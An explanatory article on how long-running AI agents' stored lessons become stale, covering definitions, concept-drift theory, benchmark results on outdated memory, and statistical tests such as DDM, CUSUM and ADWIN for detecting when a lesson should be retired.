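# How long-running AI agents can recognize and retire lessons that no longer apply

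## What a lesson is and what makes it stale

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses actions such as running a command, filling in a web form or sending a payment. Many agents discard what they found out when a task ends. A *persistent agent* keeps a memory across tasks or sessions and acts on it later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on such systems, gives the examples of a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks and a support agent that carries one case through many sessions.

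A long-running agent stores records of events, facts about people or projects, and sometimes advice to itself. A *lesson* is a rule, heuristic or procedure that the agent drew from its own experience and stored to guide later action. Lessons save an agent from repeating its mistakes, but they can become stale. A *stale* lesson was sound when the agent learned it, but its advice no longer fits because tools, data or tasks have changed. Stale lessons can be hard to recognize because an agent that acts on one may see nothing go wrong.

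### How an agent writes and uses a lesson

Three systems are early examples of the practice. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a short critique of each failed attempt and keeps the latest few in its context while it retries the task. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent compares its successes and failures across many tasks and keeps a running list of general insights. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), an agent extracts whole routines from past web tasks and adds them to its text memory.

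Surveys divide the life of a memory differently. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers it from construction through management and retrieval to consolidation and forgetting, with evaluation and governance as a further operation. Ding and colleagues use a longer sequence that ends with auditing past uses of a memory and rolling back their effects. The stages that matter most for a lesson are when the agent writes, stores, retrieves and applies it.

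After one or more attempts, the model reads the trajectory, a chronological list of what the agent observed and did, and writes down what to do next time. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish raw trajectories, reflections on a single trajectory, and rules that a model abstracts from many similar ones. The more abstract text is shorter and easier to reuse, but it can lose the circumstances in which the advice worked. In ExpeL, for example, Zhao and colleagues prompted the model to leave the trials out of its rules so that the rules would be generally applicable. Such a rule need not include a date, a software version or a pointer to the episodes behind it. The omission probably did little harm in their work, since they used only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always gives the same result. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*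 (2026) instead presents WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to its source evidence so that the agent can examine that evidence.

The lesson then goes into a store outside the model, usually as text. Maintaining the store can include merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and deleting entries. In ExpeL, each new insight starts with a score of two. The score rises when the model later upvotes or edits the insight and falls when the model downvotes it. The system removes the insight when its score reaches zero.

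When a new task comes in, the system looks for stored entries that resemble it. In *MAGNET* (2026), for example, an agent that operates graphical interfaces scores the similarity between the new instruction and the names of its stored workflows, then copies the closest matches into the model's input. The score measures how closely the subjects match, not whether the workflow still works. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may remain highly relevant, so the system keeps retrieving it.

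Applying the lesson is the last step. Luo and colleagues write it as a formula, which in simplified notation reads

a ~ π(a | I, o, m), with m = Retrieve(M, o).

The model π picks an action a based on its standing instructions I, the current observation o and the memory m retrieved from the whole store M. Because a lesson is only one of these inputs, the model can ignore a lesson about clicking Refund if the page has no Refund button, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

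Researchers have studied some of these stages more than others. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieval and 200 on writing. Only 87 touch on validating a memory before the agent relies on it, and 66 on forgetting.

A lesson tells an agent what to do, whereas the agent has to work that out from a stored fact such as "the refund window is thirty days." *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating procedural memory, which covers how to perform tasks, from factual knowledge. The difference matters for staleness because a fact can become false, but an instruction such as "click Refund" is neither true nor false and can only be judged by whether it is still good advice.

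Voyager, an agent for open-ended exploration, keeps a library of executable skills, which are pieces of code that a machine can run. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) draws the more important boundary between systems where a language model still decides each step using what the agent retrieves, and compiled workflows, which run by themselves and call a model only at points their designers or compiler marked. Voyager, ExpeL, Reflexion and Agent Workflow Memory all belong to the first group. A model using a lesson therefore has a chance to notice at every step that conditions have changed. Ding and colleagues observe that, in practice, skills, facts and records of events often sit in one store as the same kind of text entry, with only a tag to tell them apart.

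### Three example lessons

Lesson A, "Click Refund in the Orders tab," belongs to a customer-service agent that works in a web shop's administration panel. The shop redesigns the panel and moves refunds to a Payments page. The next time the agent follows the lesson, it finds no Refund button there. The failure is immediately visible, wastes a few steps, and leaves little doubt about which lesson caused it.

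Lesson B belongs to a coding agent: "Run the tests one file at a time, because the parallel runner deadlocks" (its processes wait for one another forever). After the runner's maintainers fix the bug, the agent keeps running the files one at a time. Every test still passes or fails as it should and no error ever appears, but a job that might take two minutes takes twenty.

Lesson C belongs to an agent that pays bills: "This phone number belongs to Ana, so pay this account." The agent pays whichever account a payment service has on file for the number. Ana gives up the number, the phone company reassigns it, and the new holder signs up with the same service. The agent's next payment goes to the new holder, and the service confirms it as usual.

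### What counts as stale

As defined at the start, a lesson is stale if it was sound when the agent learned it but is unsound now because the world or the task has changed. A lesson is sound at a given time if its advice is right for the situations that its wording covers and that can arise at that time. Advice is right if no other option readily available to the agent would serve the task clearly better, counting time, money and risk.

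The standard includes cost because of Lesson B. If "sound" meant only "leads to a correct result", B would stay sound forever. Under this standard, a lesson can go stale because something better has appeared, even if everything the lesson mentions still works.

Several other faults look like staleness to the agent. The simplest is a lesson that was wrong from the start. Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL its scoring scheme partly because even a successful run can be suboptimal and mislead the model that draws insights from it. Suppose the test runner hung because the disk was full. Someone cleared the disk, the agent switched to running single test files soon after, and it credited the switch with fixing the hang. Lesson B would then have been wrong when the agent learned it, so a later change didn't make it stale.

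In a harder case, the runner hangs because the machine has a low memory limit. The agent wrongly blames a defect in the runner, but its advice to run one file at a time does avoid the hang. Months later, an administrator raises the limit. The lesson is now stale because that change made its advice wrong, even though its explanation was never true. An agent that checked the lesson against the runner's release notes would find no fix there and would keep following it.

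A lesson can also be too broad, which means it was already wrong for some of the situations it covered when the agent wrote it. If the shop had always refunded gift cards on a separate page, lesson A needed a condition from the beginning. Cao (2026) describes a borderline case in *Procedural Memory Under Change*. A shopping agent has learned to find the cheapest acceptable item in each requested category and add up the prices, but then it gets a task with a bundle discount. In one of Cao's test tasks, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $8 together, while another pair costs $7 after a $5 discount.

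The old routine is stale if the shop introduced bundle discounts after the agent learned it. If the discounts already existed and the agent had never met one, the routine was too broad. The text in memory is the same in both cases, and both can lead to the same overpayment, so an agent that knows only about the failure cannot tell which happened. It may not need to, because in either case it can *narrow* the lesson, which means keeping it and adding a condition, here that no bundle discount applies.

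Age and disuse are easier to distinguish from staleness in principle, though memory systems often use them as a stand-in for it. Ding and colleagues describe designs modelled on human forgetting, which gradually give less weight to memories that the agent seldom uses. In these designs, a lesson about renewing a security certificate, which the agent needs once a year, fades sooner than one it uses daily, even if the renewal procedure has never changed. A lesson can also be stale before any result shows it. If no customer has asked for a refund since the shop redesigned its panel, Lesson A still has an unbroken record of success, but it became stale on the day of the redesign. Staleness depends on whether the advice still fits the world, and the record of results is only evidence of that.

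The definition works least well for the last contrast, lessons that are only temporarily inapplicable. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice outdated memories, describes a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions a leg broken at basketball. An agent that has learned to answer this user's commuting questions with bike routes should stop doing so. Under a literal reading of the definition, the lesson is stale, because the advice was sound until the injury made it unsound. But an agent that *retired* the lesson, taking it out of active use, would have to learn it again when the leg healed.

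"Unsound now" therefore has to mean unsound for the period of future use for which the agent is keeping the lesson. By this definition, the broken leg suspends the bike lesson. A move from Seattle to Portland, another of the benchmark's examples, ends a lesson about which Seattle bus to take. The definition requires a forecast of how long an interruption will last, and when that is uncertain, so is whether the lesson is unsound. For example, some people never cycle again after an injury, and on the day of the accident neither the user nor the agent knows whether the user will.

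*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents can also spoil good lessons by repeatedly rewriting them. Only the text has changed in that case, not the world, so restoring an earlier wording repairs the lesson. That would not work for lesson C, because no earlier wording would bring back Ana's number.

### A change in situations and a change in the right response

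Research on *concept drift*, which predates language-model agents by decades, has precise terms for these changes. Let x be the situation an agent faces and y the right response to it. P(x) is the probability that a given situation occurs, and P(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is the probability that a given response is right in that situation. The joint probability of x and y is the product P(x)P(y|x), so it can change through either factor. *Distribution shift* refers to any such change.

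*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes real drift, a change in P(y|x), from virtual drift, a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same. It gives the example of a program that selects property news for someone looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the writing style, the drift is virtual, because the articles look different but the same ones are relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, the drift is real, because articles on holiday homes are now relevant, even though the articles may look exactly as before. From here on, "concept drift" means only real drift, in which the right response changes.

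*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives an equivalent way to think about drift in terms of time. P(y|x) drifts if knowing the date helps someone who already knows the situation predict the right response. The date helps with lesson B because the right response when the tests need running was to run single files in March and is to use the parallel runner in June.

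Concept drift makes a lesson stale, but a change in P(x) alone does not. If refund requests double, the agent uses lesson A twice as often, and the lesson is as sound as before. If the requests stop, the lesson goes unused. A change in P(x) can still cause failures by bringing in cases that the lesson's wording always covered wrongly, such as a wave of gift-card refunds, and these failures are easy to mistake for staleness. The two kinds of change also require different evidence. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real concept drift typically requires labeled data, meaning cases with known right answers, so an agent that only watches which tasks come in will not find out that the test runner works again.

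Deciding what to count as part of x is complicated. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced many apparent changes of rule to a *hidden context*, a circumstance that affects the right response but that the learner cannot see. One of their examples is a program that learned to move work between computers in a cluster. It had access only to the lengths of processor and disk queues, but whether a given queue meant that a machine was overloaded depended on the kind of work in progress. When the workload changed, the same queue lengths required a different response.

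Lesson B fits this pattern. If x includes only the fact that tests need running, P(y|x) changed when the maintainers fixed the runner. If x also includes the runner's version number, P(y|x) never changed, because running single files was always right for the old version and running in parallel was always right for the new one.

In hindsight, every stale lesson left out a condition, which could suggest that staleness is an illusion. But an agent writing a lesson cannot list every circumstance that might ever matter, including redesigns that nobody has planned yet. The definition therefore judges a new lesson only against situations that can arise at the time. The agent should still include any relevant circumstance that is both foreseeable and visible, such as a version number. When the version changes, the lesson no longer matches the situation, so it does not go stale. This does not work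 for Lesson C, because nothing about a phone number shows that its holder has changed.

### How changes arrive

A *regime* is a period during which the right response to each situation stays the same. One regime can replace another quickly or slowly. The 2026 benchmarking framework records where each such change, or drift, starts and ends. The distance between those two points is the drift's width.

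A sudden drift has a width of zero. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration. An overnight redesign would be a sudden drift for lesson A. In a gradual drift, the old and new regimes overlap for a while, and the new one appears more and more often. If a shop moved its staff to the new panel a few accounts at a time, lesson A would work on some accounts and fail on others during the transition. In an incremental drift, a single relation passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. A lesson such as "wait thirty seconds for the export to finish" could become stale this way as a database grows.

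If the panel fails to load once, that is not drift, because the right response to refund requests has not changed. Gama and colleagues list telling drift apart from one-off deviations as one of the field's main difficulties. If an agent drops a lesson after one bad result, it will lose many good ones, but waiting for certainty means following bad ones for longer.

Some regimes return. In Widmer and Kubat's example, the rules for predicting the weather vary with the season, and last winter's rules apply again next winter. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change, so it treats predictable seasonal differences as part of the concept. The same reasoning applies to lessons. If the shop switches to a special panel layout every December, the agent can add "except in December" to lesson A instead of retiring it. When old regimes return unpredictably, the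 agent can't write such a condition. Widmer and Kubat's programs handled this case by storing old rules. When they detected signs of a change of context, they tested whether a stored rule fitted the new examples better than the current one. This gives an agent a reason to keep the full record of a retired lesson instead of deleting it.

Some changes are *silent changes*, which come with no message, error or new version number. The phone company's reassignment of Ana's number is silent to the paying agent. The repair of the test runner probably is not, since a fix usually comes with a new version and a line in the release notes. But an agent that follows lesson B has little reason to read those notes. An announcement helps only if the agent sees it and connects it with the lesson.

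Chao and colleagues use the term *implicit conflict* for the large middle ground between an open announcement and complete silence. In an implicit conflict, a new observation and ordinary knowledge of the world together rule out an earlier belief, though nothing in the conversation has explicitly withdrawn it. Their user from Seattle never reports moving away but mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Both remarks concern where the user lives. The broken leg requires a further inference, because the user reports a change in health and the agent has to work out what it means for the commute. The same kind of evidence could arise for Lesson C. A colleague of Ana's might write that Ana can now be reached at another number, without mentioning the old one. The message does not prove that the old number has a new holder, but a person about to send money to it would stop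 and ask.

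## When a stale lesson does harm and when it does not

A lesson can be stale without doing harm. Cao separates three claims: that a lesson doesn't fit the task, that the agent made an error, and that the lesson caused the error. An agent may read outdated advice and ignore it. It may also fail a task that it would have failed without any lesson.

To tell these cases apart, we need a *no-memory baseline*, which is the same agent doing the same tasks without stored lessons. Even with this baseline, the cause of the harm can be unclear. In a pilot, Cao asked a language model for the cheapest way to buy four units of almonds and three of rice crackers from a table that listed almonds at both $7.40 and $3.20. Without a lesson, the model found the right total of $20.00. With a stored shopping routine, it chose the more expensive almonds and reported $36.80. It did the same with a version of the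 routine rewritten for tables.

The error appeared only when the model had a lesson, but both versions of the routine told the model to take the lowest price among the valid products, and following that advice leads to the $3.20 almonds. If the text caused the error, it did so in some way other than through its advice. Cao ran follow-up tests for two possible patterns, a pull towards certain rows of the table and confusion between products and their prices, and established neither. The cause is still unknown. Evidence against a lesson is stronger when the agent makes the particular mistake that following the outdated advice would produce, so Cao specified those mistakes in advance for later tests.

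### When memory becomes worse than none

Whether a whole memory does harm depends on the balance between its stale lessons and its valid ones. Let b be the share of tasks that the agent completes without memory. On each task, the system retrieves a valid lesson with probability v, a stale one with probability s, and otherwise nothing. The agent follows a valid lesson with probability f_v and a stale one with probability f_s. G is the average gain from following a valid lesson and L the average loss from following a stale one, both compared with working without memory. If an ignored lesson changes nothing, the success rate with memory is

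b + v·f_v·G − s·f_s·L,

and memory is worse than none when

s·f_s·L > v·f_v·G.

The left side is the chance that the system retrieves a stale lesson, times the chance that the agent follows it, times the damage. The right side is the benefit of the lessons that are still valid.

A simple case shows how the condition behaves. Suppose that following a valid lesson always leads to success and following a stale one always leads to failure. A valid lesson then helps only on tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed, so G is 1 − b if lessons come up equally often on easy and hard tasks. A stale lesson hurts only on tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, so L is b. If the agent cannot tell the two kinds of lesson apart, f_v equals f_s and both drop out. The condition becomes s·b > v·(1 − b), which rearranges to

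s / (s + v) > 1 − b.

In this case, memory does net harm once the stale share of the retrieved lessons exceeds the agent's failure rate without memory.

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks without memory, and its memory supplies a valid lesson on 60 tasks and a stale one on 20. Suppose also that following a valid lesson always leads to success and following a stale one always leads to failure. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) provides a rough figure for how often an agent follows a lesson. In tasks where a fact had changed, agents with the latest value in their retrieved memory acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases, or 55%. At that rate, valid lessons add 60 × 0.55 × 0.3 = 9.9 successes and stale ones remove 20 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 7.7, for a net gain of about two. If ten of the valid lessons go stale, the gain falls to 8.3 and the loss rises to 11.6, so the agent would do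 better without memory. But if the agent learned to follow stale lessons only 20% of the time, the loss would shrink to 4.2 and the same memory would be worth keeping.

The share of stale lessons an agent can tolerate depends heavily on how well it performs without memory. In the simple case, an agent that completes 20% of its tasks unaided gains from memory until 80% of the retrieved lessons are stale, while one that completes 90% gains only until 10% are stale. A store of lessons that helped a weak model could therefore harm a stronger successor, unless the successor is also better at rejecting bad advice.

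Researchers have measured cases near both ends of this range. Mishra and Mishra built tasks that require a fact from an earlier session, such as a refund amount the agent had agreed with a customer. Agents without memory completed none of these tasks, so even a very stale memory couldn't have lowered their success rate. At the other end, in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) silently altered the records that tasks depended on. An agent with ordinary retrieval memory then succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% without memory.

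Success rates don't measure all of the harm a stale lesson does. Lesson B, which tells a coding agent to run its tests one file at a time, never makes a run fail, but it wastes eighteen minutes per run in the earlier example. Lesson C can lead an agent to send a payment to a stranger, and one such payment may cost more than the agent saved by skipping a hundred lookups. G and L therefore need to be in units that account for these harms, such as money, and a memory that raises the success rate can still fail the test.

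### What happened when GitLab changed

A software update can make many lessons stale at once. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) studied this in *SKILL.nb* with 180 tasks on GitLab, a web application for storing code and tracking problems. They let three agents build up memory on version 15.7, then upgraded the site to versions 16.11 and 18.9, keeping the project data. On each new version, they ran every agent once starting from an empty memory and once with its old memory. In the runs with old memory, they restored the same memory snapshot before each task so the agent could not relearn the site.

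Two of the agents, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, keep their memory as text that goes into the model's input. Agent Workflow Memory stores routines, and ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from past successes and failures. The third agent is SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system. The table gives success rates in percent, with changes in percentage points calculated before rounding.

| Agent | 16.11, fresh | 16.11, old memory | Change | 18.9, fresh | 18.9, old memory | Change |
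|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3 | 33.9 | −14.4 | 48.9 | 34.4 | −14.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7 | 41.1 | −10.6 | 50.0 | 38.9 | −11.1 |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7 | 60.0 | −1.7 | 61.1 | 61.7 | +0.6 |

On version 18.9, Agent Workflow Memory completed 88 tasks from a fresh start and 62 with its old memory. With its old memory, SKILL.nb completed three fewer tasks than from a fresh start on 16.11 and one more on 18.9, differences that could easily be chance. Every agent that started fresh did better on the new versions than on 15.7, so the new versions were not harder.

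El Hattami and colleagues found that the old memories often held details of the former interface, such as button identifiers and procedures that relied on the page's layout. Such details can go out of date when the interface changes. In version 15.7, for example, a user sees a project's history by clicking the number of commits (saved changes) in the project summary. Version 16.11 has a separate History button, and version 18.9 moves that button.

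The comparison shows that old memory was worse than starting over, but it doesn't show that old memory was worse than no memory, because an agent that started fresh could still learn from earlier tasks on the new version. The comparison didn't include CodeAct, an agent without lasting memory that was used in other tests. CodeAct had completed 31.2% of GitLab tasks on the original version, close to what Agent Workflow Memory managed on the new versions with its old memory. The other agents scored several points higher on the new versions when they started fresh, so CodeAct probably would have scored higher there too. Agent Workflow Memory may well have done worse with its old lessons than it would have with none.

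### Why gates and a fallback helped

SKILL.nb stores a workflow as a series of steps. A step can hold the same instruction in three forms: code, a procedure in ordinary language, and a short statement of intent. Small programs called *gates* check the page before and after the step. For example, when a step opens the form for a merge request (a proposal to add changes to a project's code), the gate after it checks that the web address is correct and that the page shows controls for the source and target branches.

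If the gate before a step fails, the agent tries to repair the mismatch on the spot. It then tries the code, the procedure and the intent, in that order, until one produces a result that passes the gate after the step.

Lesson A could take the same form. Its code would click Refund in the Orders tab, its procedure would be to open the order and find the refund control, and its intent would be to refund the customer. After the shop moves refunds to the Payments page, the click fails and the procedure may fail too, but the intent is still right, so the agent loses a shortcut but can still finish the task. In the harm condition, gates reduce f_s by stopping the agent from following stale advice, and the fallback reduces L by giving it something useful to do next.

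Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank also store text and lost the most, so ordinary language alone doesn't explain the result. They lacked a check on whether each step had worked and a separate record of the goal, free of interface details. Retirement doesn't explain the result either. SKILL.nb can retire workflows that need too much repair, but in the runs with old memory the researchers discarded all lasting updates between tasks, so the stale steps stayed in the store, where they did little damage.

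The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. On 258 difficult tasks with no version change, SKILL.nb succeeded on 38.4%, compared with 32.6% when El Hattami and colleagues removed the gates and 31.0% when they removed the fallback. The margins of error, about six points either way, overlap, and the researchers did not repeat this comparison on the upgraded sites. Gates can check only what the browser shows, so they would probably miss the problem with lesson C, since the payment service shows the same confirmation whoever receives the money.

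### Failures on altered websites

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a wider range of changes. Its 355 tasks cover GitLab, the online-shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. Four kinds of agent learned skills on an original site and then reused them on altered sites with the same tasks and scoring. Some alterations changed the site's version or visual theme. Others changed the layout and underlying page code, or added pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks.

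Across all four agents, the success rate was 40.97% on the unmodified sites (old and new versions together), 35.23% with altered layouts and 18.69% with pop-ups. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.83% on the unmodified sites to 16.70% with altered layouts and 27.60% with pop-ups. The success rate of one agent, ASI, fell from 53.65% on the original sites to 41.84% on the new versions, and to 15.79% on new versions with pop-ups.

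These figures show that errors occurred, but not how many came from stale skills. A pop-up also hinders agents that have no skills. It doesn't make a skill stale in the sense used here, because the skill's advice is right again once the agent closes the window.

If skills matter only in tasks where the agent calls them, ASI called them too rarely for them to explain its whole 38-point fall. It made 18 skill calls per 100 tasks on the original sites and 5 per 100 on the new versions with pop-ups. Even if every call on the original sites had rescued a task and every call on the new versions had ruined one, skills would account for only 23 points, leaving at least 15 to other causes.

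Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss without changing the skills. They froze ASI's library and added a step that ranks possible actions by whether the current page allows them. Average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%, with the largest gain on the original sites with pop-ups, from 26.68% to 33.23%. The agent also called skills more often, 15 times per 100 tasks instead of 6. Checking the page apparently helped it find uses for skills that still worked, as well as avoid those that had failed.

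Ren and Zhang describe another benchmark, WK-Drift, as showing that agents can do worse with outdated procedural memory than with no memory. It compares tasks from before and after a change, but the agent is told what has changed. It also lacks a matched set of tasks in an unchanged world, which would help separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the tasks.

### An old statement beside its replacement

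A more controlled experiment changes only one item in memory. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the current fact remained, but an obsolete version of it replaced one of the unrelated statements.

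Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. With the obsolete statement present, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B, a newer model about twice its size, fell to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a model went from right to wrong, it gave the obsolete answer, which is the mistake we would expect if that particular memory caused the error.

The experiment shows less about why the models chose the old answer, because many of the facts it presented as current were false in the real world. One question had Thomas Kyd as the current author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, as the obsolete one. The obsolete statement therefore often agreed with what the models had learned in training, and Poikarayil and colleagues note that they can't separate the influence of the statement from that of training. This memory was also no worse than having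 none, since Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 questions right when it had no statements to read, though that test used a different prompt.

The effect is smaller in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), which tested conclusions drawn from facts that were later corrected. These conclusions resemble lessons more than bare facts do. Accuracy on 462 questions fell from 99.6% to 90.7% when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory beside the corrected fact. With an unrelated statement of the same form and length in its place, accuracy was 99.1%, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.

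Mishra and Mishra saw a similar effect in agents that take actions. On tasks where a fact had been updated, agents with a store that overwrites old values succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of work. Adding a second store that retrieves past records, including old values, lowered the range to 50% to 80%, even though the correct value was still in memory.

### Cao's null result and how to reconcile it

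After the pilot, Cao ran 32 tests designed to provoke errors from an outdated shopping routine, and none of the predicted errors appeared. The tests covered four kinds of mismatch. In one, the routine added up the lowest price in each category without mentioning quantities, while the task asked for four units of one product and three of another. An agent that followed the routine exactly would have reported $5, but the model gave the correct $17 every time. It also found the bundle discount described earlier, even when it had to match promotion codes to work out which products qualified.

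This is evidence that a model can read a routine that no longer fits and still solve the task, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Only 18 of the 32 runs could have shown harm, because eight were controls in which the predicted error could not arise and six others supplied no lesson. Even if those 18 were independent samples, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. All the runs used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and Cao ran each combination of task and lesson only once. Cao also couldn't tell whether the model ignored the routine, gave it little weight or corrected an early mistake.

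The most important limitation is probably that a short prompt contained every price, quantity and discount. A lesson saves effort by letting an agent look up less, and here the agent had nothing to look up. On GitLab, the agent could see only the current page, so a stale instruction could send it the wrong way before it saw any contrary evidence. In Ren and Zhang's tests, an agent that remembered an answer could give it without looking up the record that had changed.

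*GLOVE* (2026) includes cases where an agent can't tell that a lesson is stale by looking at the page. In one, a shopping task asks for a "warm color", which used to mean yellow and now means red. The instruction and the page are the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only from the reward after the purchase.

The models that Poikarayil and colleagues tested had the current fact in front of them, so missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The memories also differed in content. Cao's routine described a method and left out old prices and answers, so the model still had to work from the table, whereas an obsolete statement gives the model an answer to copy. The results would be consistent with each other if stale memory does the most harm when it lets the agent act without checking current evidence, or when it offers an old answer that the model already treats as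 more plausible than the new one.

Cao proposes making the current evidence harder to reach while keeping the task solvable and retaining the no-memory baseline. In the shopping task, a researcher could move the bundle discount to a separate page the agent must open. In another condition, the researcher could leave the discount in view but add the old $8 total to the memory. Errors only in the separate-page version would suggest that the agent skipped the evidence, while errors with the discount in view would suggest competition from the old answer. The test would need repeated runs on several models, because the same obsolete statements lowered one model's score by 55 points and another's by 12.

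## Detecting staleness from a lesson's record of results

Comparing results against a no-memory baseline can show that a lesson does harm, but it requires doing each task twice, which an agent at work can seldom do. The agent can instead record how each use of the lesson turns out. If a lesson that used to fail once in ten uses now fails six times in ten, something has probably changed, and the agent can notice this without knowing what. Quality control in factories has long relied on statistical tests for such increases, and the same mathematics works for lessons.

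A result is evidence about a lesson's advice only if the agent followed that advice, and Mishra and Mishra found that agents often ignore what they retrieve. The method also relies on counting failures, so it can't catch a lesson like B, which wastes time but doesn't cause failures.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed a test for programs that sort examples into classes. It carries over to lessons if we treat each use as a prediction and each failure as an error. After i uses, the method calculates the failure rate so far and its standard deviation, which measures how far a rate from that many uses typically strays by chance:

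p_i = failures / i

s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i) / i )

While nothing changes, s_i shrinks as the record grows, so p_i + s_i tends to fall. The method remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest and calls them p_min and s_min. It then compares each new result with two levels:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

Suppose a lesson has failed 10 times in 100 uses and p + s is at its lowest at use 100. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, which puts the warning level at 0.16 and the alarm level at 0.19. The world then changes, and the lesson starts to fail 60% of the time. Six uses after the change, the expected number of failures is 13.6 in 106, so p is 0.128, s is 0.032, and p + s just passes the warning level. Thirteen uses after the change, the expected number is 17.8 in 113, so p + s is 0.158 + 0.034 = 0.192,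 which passes the alarm level.

At that point, the program replaces its old model with one trained on the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm. An agent could similarly write a replacement lesson from the last eight uses, which probably all came after the change. If the failure rate drops back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and changes nothing.

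Gama and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with known changes. On one data set with abrupt changes, it cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. A simpler learner gained little on most of the data sets and did slightly worse on a few. On census data collected at a single point in time, where the right answers should have been stable, the method never signaled a change.

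The method's main weakness is that p_i covers every use since the last reset, so a long good record delays the detection of new failures. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, points out the same drawback. If the lesson in the example had been used 1,000 times before the change instead of 100, the alarm would come after 39 more uses instead of 13. The most trusted lessons would therefore take the longest to retire. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes two later variants that address this problem. RDDM discards old samples, and FHDDM compares the error rate in a recent window with the lowest rate seen so far.

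A perfect record, by contrast, makes the alarm too sensitive. If a lesson has never failed, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the alarm level is also zero and the first failure triggers it, even if that failure was accidental. The method's statistics also assume more than 30 examples, which many lessons never reach.

### Cumulative sums and adaptive windows

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead of a failure rate. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule for updating it:

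W_n = max( 0, W_{n−1} + ln( f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n) ) ), starting from W_0 = 0

Here f₀(x) is the probability of result x before the change and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. In the example, a failure has probability 0.1 before and 0.6 after, so each failure adds ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the score and each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

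While the lesson is sound, successes keep pulling the score back to zero. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of successes doesn't delay the alarm when failures begin. With the threshold b set to ln(1,000) = 6.91, which keeps false alarms to at most about one per 1,000 uses, four failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. After the change, the score rises by 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 per use on average, so the alarm comes after about nine uses.

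However, the designer has to guess the new failure rate in advance. If the lesson in the example starts to fail 30% of the time instead of 60%, the score falls by 0.03 per use on average, and only an unusual run of failures will trigger the alarm. The designer can set the test for a smaller change, but it will then react more slowly to a large one.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, avoid this guess. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly cuts it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

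ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

it drops the oldest results and carries on with a shorter window. The user chooses only δ, which limits the risk of a false alarm. When nothing changes, the window grows and the estimate of the failure rate gets more precise. After a change, the window shrinks until it holds mostly new results, so the agent gets an up-to-date failure rate along with the alarm.

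In the example, the two averages are 0.1 and 0.6, so ε has to fall below 0.5. With δ at 0.05, that takes 23 uses after the change.

| Test | Uses until alarm, after 100 earlier uses | Uses until alarm, after 1,000 earlier uses | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift Detection Method | 13 | 39 | the warning and alarm levels |
| CUSUM | 9 | 9 | both failure rates and a threshold |
| ADWIN | 23 | 24 | δ |

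The three tests have different risks of false alarms here, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. ADWIN is slow partly because its formula holds for any sample size and any pattern of results, which makes it cautious. The MOA chapter recommends using less strict tests inside ADWIN in practice, since they react faster at the same rate of false alarms.

### Detection delay and false retirement

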